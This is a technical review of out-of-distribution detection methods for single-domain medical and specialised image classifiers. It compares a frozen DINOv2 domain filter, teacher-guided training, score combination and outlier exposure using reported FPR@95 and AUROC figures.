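The colon classifier may receive a misfiled chest X-ray or an unfamiliar type of tissue. Frozen DINOv2 would catch the X-ray but probably miss the tissue, while the fine-tuned classifier does somewhat better on the tissue but may accept the X-ray. Yang and colleagues propose a remedy in each of their papers on single-domain data. *Domain Feature Collapse* runs a frozen model in front of the classifier, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* uses the frozen model only during training, as a teacher.

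### What a single average hides

Suppose a share p of all OOD inputs are in-domain, meaning new classes, and the rest come from other domains. Since AUROC compares random OOD images with random ID images, the overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − p) × AUROC(out-of-domain) + p × AUROC(in-domain)

Frozen DINOv2 has 99.63% on other domains and 62.31% on new classes. The teacher-guided ResNet-50 with the Mahalanobis score has 95.57% and 77.57%, according to the summary tables of Yang and colleagues. The two are equal when

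99.63 − 37.32p = 95.57 − 18.00p

which gives p = 4.06 / 19.32, or about 21%.

| In-domain share of OOD inputs | Frozen DINOv2, AUROC (%) | Teacher-guided ResNet-50, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| 10% | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| 21% | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| 50% | 81.0 | 86.6 |
| 100% | 62.3 | 77.6 |

An ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 scores 91.21% and 72.35%, so it outperforms the frozen model only when new classes make up more than about 46% of OOD inputs.

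The choice of test sets can therefore determine which detector ranks first. A benchmark that gave equal weight to eight out-of-domain sets and one set of withheld classes would have p = 1/9 and would rank the frozen model first, with 95.5% against 93.6%, although that model misses most new classes. At p = 21%, both detectors have an overall AUROC of 91.8%, which doesn't show that one is far worse at recognising new tissue. A hospital doesn't know its own p in advance, because p depends on how often files are misrouted and how often new diseases appear.

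FPR@95 can be even more misleading. Under one convention, it is measured with the detector set to catch 95% of OOD images. Suppose there are 1,000 OOD images, of which 40 show new tissue types and the rest come from other domains. The detector has to catch 950, so it can miss all 40 images of new tissue types and still meet the requirement. Its FPR@95 would then reflect only how well it detects other domains, so new-domain and new-class detection need separate figures.

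### The domain filter

The domain filter of Yang and colleagues splits the decision between two networks. Setting it up takes two steps:

1. Run all the ID training images through frozen DINOv2 and measure each one's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among them.
2. Set the threshold at the distance that covers 99% of the training images.

A new image then goes through two checks:

1. If its distance in DINOv2's feature space exceeds the threshold, the detector flags it as out-of-domain and stops.
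2. Otherwise, an ordinary detector scores it using the fine-tuned classifier's own features or logits, and flags it if that score exceeds a second threshold.

An X-ray should fail the first check, but a new tissue type will usually pass because DINOv2 embeds it among the known tissue. The second check has to catch the new tissue type.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter with three second detectors. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, averaged over ten datasets without the rocks:

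| Fine-tuned network and second detector | Out-of-domain, no filter | Out-of-domain, filter | In-domain, no filter | In-domain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, kNN | 25.8 | 2.5 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 47.7 | 4.1 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 16.2 | 11.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| DINOv2, kNN | 25.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| DINOv2, ReAct | 36.4 | 3.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 18.5 | 2.9 | 62.5 | 62.1 |

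The filter nearly solves out-of-domain detection but barely changes in-domain detection. On colon tissue, it reduced ReAct's FPR@95 against chest X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%. With kNN, it improved the average out-of-domain result for all 11 datasets, all three training methods and all five random splits. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for each dataset, the lowest possible with five splits (1/32).

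The filter helped much less with Mahalanobis on the ResNet-50, where FPR@95 on food was still 39.1%, compared with 2.3% for kNN. The first check is the same in both cases, so it should catch the same images. The difference probably comes from how the evaluation merged the two stages into one score, and a hospital that applied the two checks as described would not have this problem.

The filter's effect on new classes also varies more than the averages suggest. For the fine-tuned DINOv2 with kNN, the filter raised in-domain FPR@95 from 69.7% to 82.6% on playing cards and from 77.6% to 87.5% on butterflies. Rejecting about 1% of ID images should raise FPR@95 by about one point, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the number of neighbours, which the researchers tuned. The tuning also used validation images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the out-of-domain test collections, so the out-of-domain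 results may be slightly optimistic.

### False alarms and the rock dataset

By design, about 1% of familiar images fail the first check, whatever the second detector does. If a laboratory processes 10,000 familiar patches a day, that means about 100 false alarms. If ten misfiled images arrive on the same day, there are about ten false alarms for each misfiled image.

Some published figures, such as 0.2% on colon tissue with kNN, are below this floor. This is possible if the evaluation ranked the rejected images by their distance from the training data, which amounts to using a stricter threshold. The floor still applies when the threshold is fixed at 99%.

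Keeping more of the training images lowers the floor but lets more foreign images through. The rocks show how badly this can go. These are out-of-domain FPR@95 values for the ResNet-50 with kNN, in percent:

| Training images kept by the filter | Rock | Average of the other ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.8 | 25.8 |
| 99.9% | 60.1 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 98% | 27.9 | 2.2 |

The rock training set has only about 1,250 images, so about 12 of them lie beyond the 99% threshold. If more than a dozen of the images are like the marble countertop, they determine where the threshold falls.

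The difficulty lies in choosing the threshold, not in DINOv2's features. Used alone with kNN, the frozen model had an FPR@95 of 6.6% on rocks, so a threshold that kept roughly 93% of rock images would have caught 95% of the foreign ones. But a developer who has no OOD examples can't know that the threshold should keep 93% of rock images but can keep 99% of colon tissue images. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether such a dataset covers a narrow domain and how much its outliers affect the threshold. Looking at the few dozen most distant training images would be a quick way to start.

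### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues try to repair the classifier's own features. They use a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and the network that will be deployed as the student. Let u(x) be the teacher's features for an image x, μ_c their average over class c, and μ their average over all the training images. The method has four steps.

First, it finds the directions in which the teacher's class averages differ, and builds the matrix that projects onto them:

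U = [μ₁ − μ, …, μ_C − μ]

P = U(UᵀU + εI)⁻¹Uᵀ

The small constant ε keeps the inverse stable. Second, it removes those directions from the teacher's features:

u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

Third, the student learns to classify the images and, through a small extra network h, to predict this remainder from its own features z:

L = L_class + λ · E[1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))]

L_class is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the weight of the second task (1 in the main experiments). The cosine compares the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. Fourth, the developer discards the teacher and h, so the deployed student runs at its normal speed. Any standard score can use the student's features.

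For example, suppose the teacher has three features and the two class averages are (2, 0, 5) and (−2, 0, 5). The overall average is (0, 0, 5), and the classes differ only in the first feature. An image with teacher features (3, 0.6, 5.8) becomes (3, 0.6, 0.8) after subtracting the overall average, then (0, 0.6, 0.8) after removing the class direction, and the student has to predict this last vector.

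The remainder no longer contains the 5 that all the images share. If that 5 represented "this is stained tissue", the student never has to learn it. Yang and colleagues describe the remainder as domain, style and acquisition cues, but it can only contain things that vary within the training domain, such as the shade of the stain. The method must therefore work indirectly. To predict the remainder, the student has to keep general visual features that a classifier doesn't need, and a digit or an X-ray is likely to have unusual values for some of them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

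With six tissue types, the projection removes at most five of the teacher's 384 directions, so the target may still contain much of what distinguishes an unknown tissue type. That could be why the method also helps detect new classes.

### Results of teacher-guided training

The table compares ordinary and teacher-guided training of a ResNet-50, using the Mahalanobis score. The first four numeric columns show FPR@95 in percent, and the last shows the change in classification accuracy in percentage points.

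| Dataset | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, guided | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, guided | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 12.7 | 0.7 | 40.6 | 26.4 | +0.1 |
| Tissue | 3.7 | 0.9 | 91.3 | 93.5 | +0.1 |
| EuroSAT | 13.7 | 1.8 | 51.4 | 43.5 | −0.1 |
| Fashion | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.5 | 64.4 | −0.1 |
| Food | 52.2 | 35.2 | 76.8 | 74.4 | +4.8 |
| Rock | 46.5 | 33.9 | 83.5 | 83.9 | +7.7 |
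| Yoga | 30.2 | 31.7 | 70.7 | 66.1 | −4.1 |
| Garbage | 14.5 | 17.9 | 57.5 | 53.2 | +2.4 |
| Average of rows | 22.5 | 15.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 | +1.4 |

The summary tables of Yang and colleagues show a larger improvement, from 25.6% to 13.9% out-of-domain and from 70.1% to 59.1% in-domain. The in-domain figure of 59.07% may be a copying error, because the same number appears for a different network and score (the guided DINOv2 with ViM), where it matches the results on the individual datasets. The in-domain AUROC is also inconsistent, listed as 77.57% although the eight datasets average 75.4%. Using 75.4% in the mixture calculation would raise the break-even share from 21% to about 24%.

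The summary figures for the guided ResNet-50 with ViM are 15.7% out-of-domain and 60.7% in-domain, consistent with the results on individual datasets. ViM is therefore the better choice for new classes.

Guidance also improved other scores on average, lowering the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 35.0% to 22.7% for kNN, from 51.3% to 42.2% for MSP and from 52.7% to 41.7% for energy. Results on single datasets could still get much worse, as on clothes, where the FPR@95 for energy rose from 15.8% to 53.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that guidance spreads the features over more directions, which can weaken softmax confidence where it already worked well.

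They also report that detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank, which measures how many directions the features use. The figure supporting this claim shows five of the eight datasets. It leaves out yoga, where effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0 but out-of-domain detection with Mahalanobis became slightly worse. The extra directions evidently aren't always useful.

Yoga is also the only dataset with a notable loss of accuracy, from 84.8% to 80.7%. Yang and colleagues think predicting the teacher's remainder may conflict with the fine distinctions between poses. But the gains on rocks and food are larger than this loss, so guidance may be useful regularisation when the classifier is weak to begin with.

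When the student was itself a DINOv2, guidance barely changed how well the distance scores detected other domains. FPR@95 went from 22.3% to 21.5% with Mahalanobis and from 31.9% to 30.0% with kNN. (The paper's text describes a slight worsening for kNN, but its tables show a slight improvement.) In-domain results improved by about four points with Mahalanobis and five with ViM. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the student starting out as a copy of its teacher, which leaves it little to learn. But the student loses much of its ability to detect other domains during fine-tuning, and one might have expected the teacher's targets to prevent that. The frozen teacher's FPR@95 is 1.1%, so most of the loss remains even with guidance.

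Detection performance also depends on the weight λ. On satellite images with ViM, in-domain FPR@95 was 31.6% at λ = 0.5, 27.8% at 1, 20.9% at 1.5 and 29.3% at 2. The best value depends on the score, and finding it requires examples of the unknown classes.

### Choosing between the filter and the teacher

The two methods can be compared on the same eight datasets. Figures are FPR@95 in percent for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, except in the first row:

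| Method | Out-of-domain | Out-of-domain without Rock | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 alone, Mahalanobis | 1.4 | 0.6 | 81.5 |
| Ordinary training, kNN | 35.0 | 31.4 | 70.3 |
| Domain filter, then kNN | 9.0 | 2.8 | 71.2 |
| Teacher-guided training, kNN | 22.7 | 20.2 | 68.4 |
| Teacher-guided training, ViM | 15.7 | 11.6 | 60.7 |

For other domains, the filter is clearly better unless the training data contain many outliers. It also works with a classifier that is already in use. However, every image has to pass through a second network, and the hospital has to store the DINOv2 features of its training images. The features of the 46,650 colon patches take up only about 72 megabytes at four bytes per number, so the main drawback is having to run the second network.

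Teacher-guided training adds no computation when the classifier runs, but it requires retraining the classifier. The teacher also has to process every training image on each pass, or about 14 million images over 300 passes for colon tissue. This method would suit a device with little computing power, or a developer who was going to retrain anyway.

A developer can do both, because the filter accepts any second detector. A teacher-guided student behind a domain filter might have an out-of-domain FPR@95 of around 3% on most datasets and an in-domain FPR@95 of around 60%. Neither paper reports this combination.

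Both methods leave new classes largely undetected. Even on colon tissue, where guidance worked best, catching 95% of patches from the withheld types would mean also flagging 264 of every 1,000 familiar patches. On kidney tissue, that number is above 900 for both the filter with kNN and guidance with Mahalanobis. The average gain from guidance is also small compared with the variation between splits, which was about 16 points either way on colon tissue and 19 on yoga poses. Yang and colleagues note that withheld classes share so much with the known ones that repairing the feature geometry can't remove the overlap.

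### Can one feature space serve both aims?

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues argue that a single feature space trained on one domain cannot maximise information about both the domain and the class, so they use two networks. Their later results count against a strong reading of this claim. Guidance improved the average results on both kinds of OOD input within one student network, so improving detection of one kind doesn't have to worsen detection of the other.

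On some datasets, a single feature space works fairly well for detecting both new domains and new classes. The guided DINOv2 with Mahalanobis had an FPR@95 of 0.03% on other domains and 24.0% on new colon tissues. On satellite images, the guided ResNet-50 with ViM had 2.2% on other domains and 20.9% on new classes at the best λ. The frozen model does only slightly better on other domains and much worse on new classes.

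Information theory doesn't support the claim either. Joining the 384 features of frozen DINOv2 to the 2,048 features of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 gives one space with 2,432 features. Adding features never reduces mutual information, so this space contains at least as much information about the domain as the DINOv2 features and at least as much about the class as the ResNet-50 features. The domain filter already uses these same features in two steps.

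It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the difficulty lies in the training and the score, rather than in a general limit on what one feature space can hold. Ordinary training on one domain does not reward a network for keeping domain information, and in a single distance over all 2,432 features, the uninformative ones could outweigh the rest. For varied classes, a large frozen model may be enough by itself. The CIFAR result of Barkley and colleagues is evidence against an earlier argument that strong near-OOD detection requires fine-tuning all of a network's weights.

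### Combining scores

Yang and colleagues prefer a filter to an average of two detectors. They argue that each detector makes the average less accurate on the inputs it handles badly. If a new tissue type looks strange in the classifier's features but familiar in DINOv2's, the DINOv2 score lowers the average. The filter avoids this because it doesn't use the DINOv2 score after an image passes the first check. The argument is reasonable, but they report no results for an averaged detector.

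Elsewhere, adding scores together has worked. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, add a signal for near-OOD images to existing detectors. Like Oh and colleagues, they start from the units of a sparse autoencoder. For each class, they do the following:

1. They select the 16 units that are most active on average for that class, and use the corresponding 16 directions in feature space.
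2. They compute the mean and covariance of the class's training images along these directions.
3. For a new image, they take the class that the classifier chose and compute the Mahalanobis distance z within its 16 directions.

They then rescale z and the existing detector's score to comparable units, using correctly classified ID images, and add them:

S(x) = existing score + 0.5z

The addition raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks trained on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score from 55.4% to 68.5%. It raised that of MDS++, a stronger variant that first scales the features to length one, from 74.7% to 78.2%. Far-OOD results improved in 321 of 378 cases, and no loss exceeded about 1.8 points.

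Much of the gain comes from the choice of directions, since 16 random directions gave none. Simple averaging of detectors doesn't explain the gain, because when Shin and Kim combined two existing detectors and then added z, near-OOD AUROC rose again in all 714 pairs. Their result is more encouraging than earlier attempts to find relevant directions from ID data alone, although the best near-OOD figures are still only about 81% to 82%.

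The method probably would not help the colon classifier. In the collapsed ResNet-50, the total variance within classes was 0.0067, or at most 0.0004 per direction on average over 16 directions. Shin and Kim add a constant of 0.001 to each variance. This constant would outweigh the variances, so the distance would weight all the directions almost equally. On Shin and Kim's own ResNet-50, weighting the directions equally lost most of the gain.

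*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports better results on both near and far sets from combining several scores with a method that trims large features. It reports that distance scores such as Mahalanobis are weak on near-OOD images. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports the same weakness for Mahalanobis but finds nearest-neighbour (kNN) distances better on both near and far sets. On the eight specialised datasets, by contrast, Mahalanobis was clearly better than kNN at detecting other domains with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. A ranking of scores from one type of data may not hold for another, which is a reason to combine scores.

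Benchmark labels for near-OOD and far-OOD also need care because they can differ between sources. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs as its near-OOD example for ImageNet, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 lists them as far-OOD.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* fine-tunes several copies of DINOv2's last block instead of combining scores. It groups the ImageNet classes by meaning and visual similarity, with one copy for each group, and a small router sends each image to one of the copies. Plain fine-tuning had made most results worse, but this method, together with a new way of blending training images, reduced the average FPR@95 from 29.3% to 17.0%. The benefit levelled off at seven groups. A classifier with six tissue types has hardly enough classes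 to divide this way.

### Training on examples of the unknown

A developer can also show the classifier some OOD images during training, a method called outlier exposure. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried several versions on photographs of apple leaves with four diseases or none. The outliers were 1,600 general photographs from a collection called ImageNet-O. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18:

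| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only, MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Outliers, flat probabilities | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Outliers, higher energy | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Outliers as a sixth class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

The first row shows another single-domain classifier failing on other domains. It did no better than guessing on cars and worse than guessing on flowers. The simplest remedy, adding a "none of these" class, worked best. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but the methods in the two rows above it used the same 1,600 images.

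Shah calls the flowers near-OOD, but every test set in the experiment comes from outside the domain of apple leaves, and no disease was left out of training. The results therefore show that training with outliers can help detect new domains, which the domain filter does without outliers. Cars and flowers may teach a network what isn't a leaf, but they contain little that would help it recognise a new leaf disease. *BootOOD* (2025) similarly warns that, in outlier exposure generally, even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions of the task. Its method makes artificial outliers from the features of ID images.

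Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the natural photographs in the other benchmarks. It also reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with an altered style. A hospital that changes its scanner could therefore lose more from the drop in accuracy than it gains from better detection.

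### A few labelled examples and specialised pretraining

Labelled examples of the known classes are easier to get than examples of unknown ones. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adapts an image-and-text model using a few labelled images per class, and reports better results than other few-shot methods on both standard and near-OOD tests. With one image per class, its FPR@95 on ImageNet was 5.86% lower than that of LoCoOp, the best competing method. All these tests use ImageNet or subsets of it, whose classes are common in the pretraining data of such models.

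The pathology detector of Kahya and colleagues is closer to what the hospital needs. It could use the same frozen features to detect both unfamiliar brain tumours and, with example slides as references, unfamiliar stains. A hospital could use such a model for both checks of the domain filter, or as the teacher in place of DINOv2. But the results on whole slides may not hold for small colon patches, since the detector did much worse on the brain tumours with patch features.
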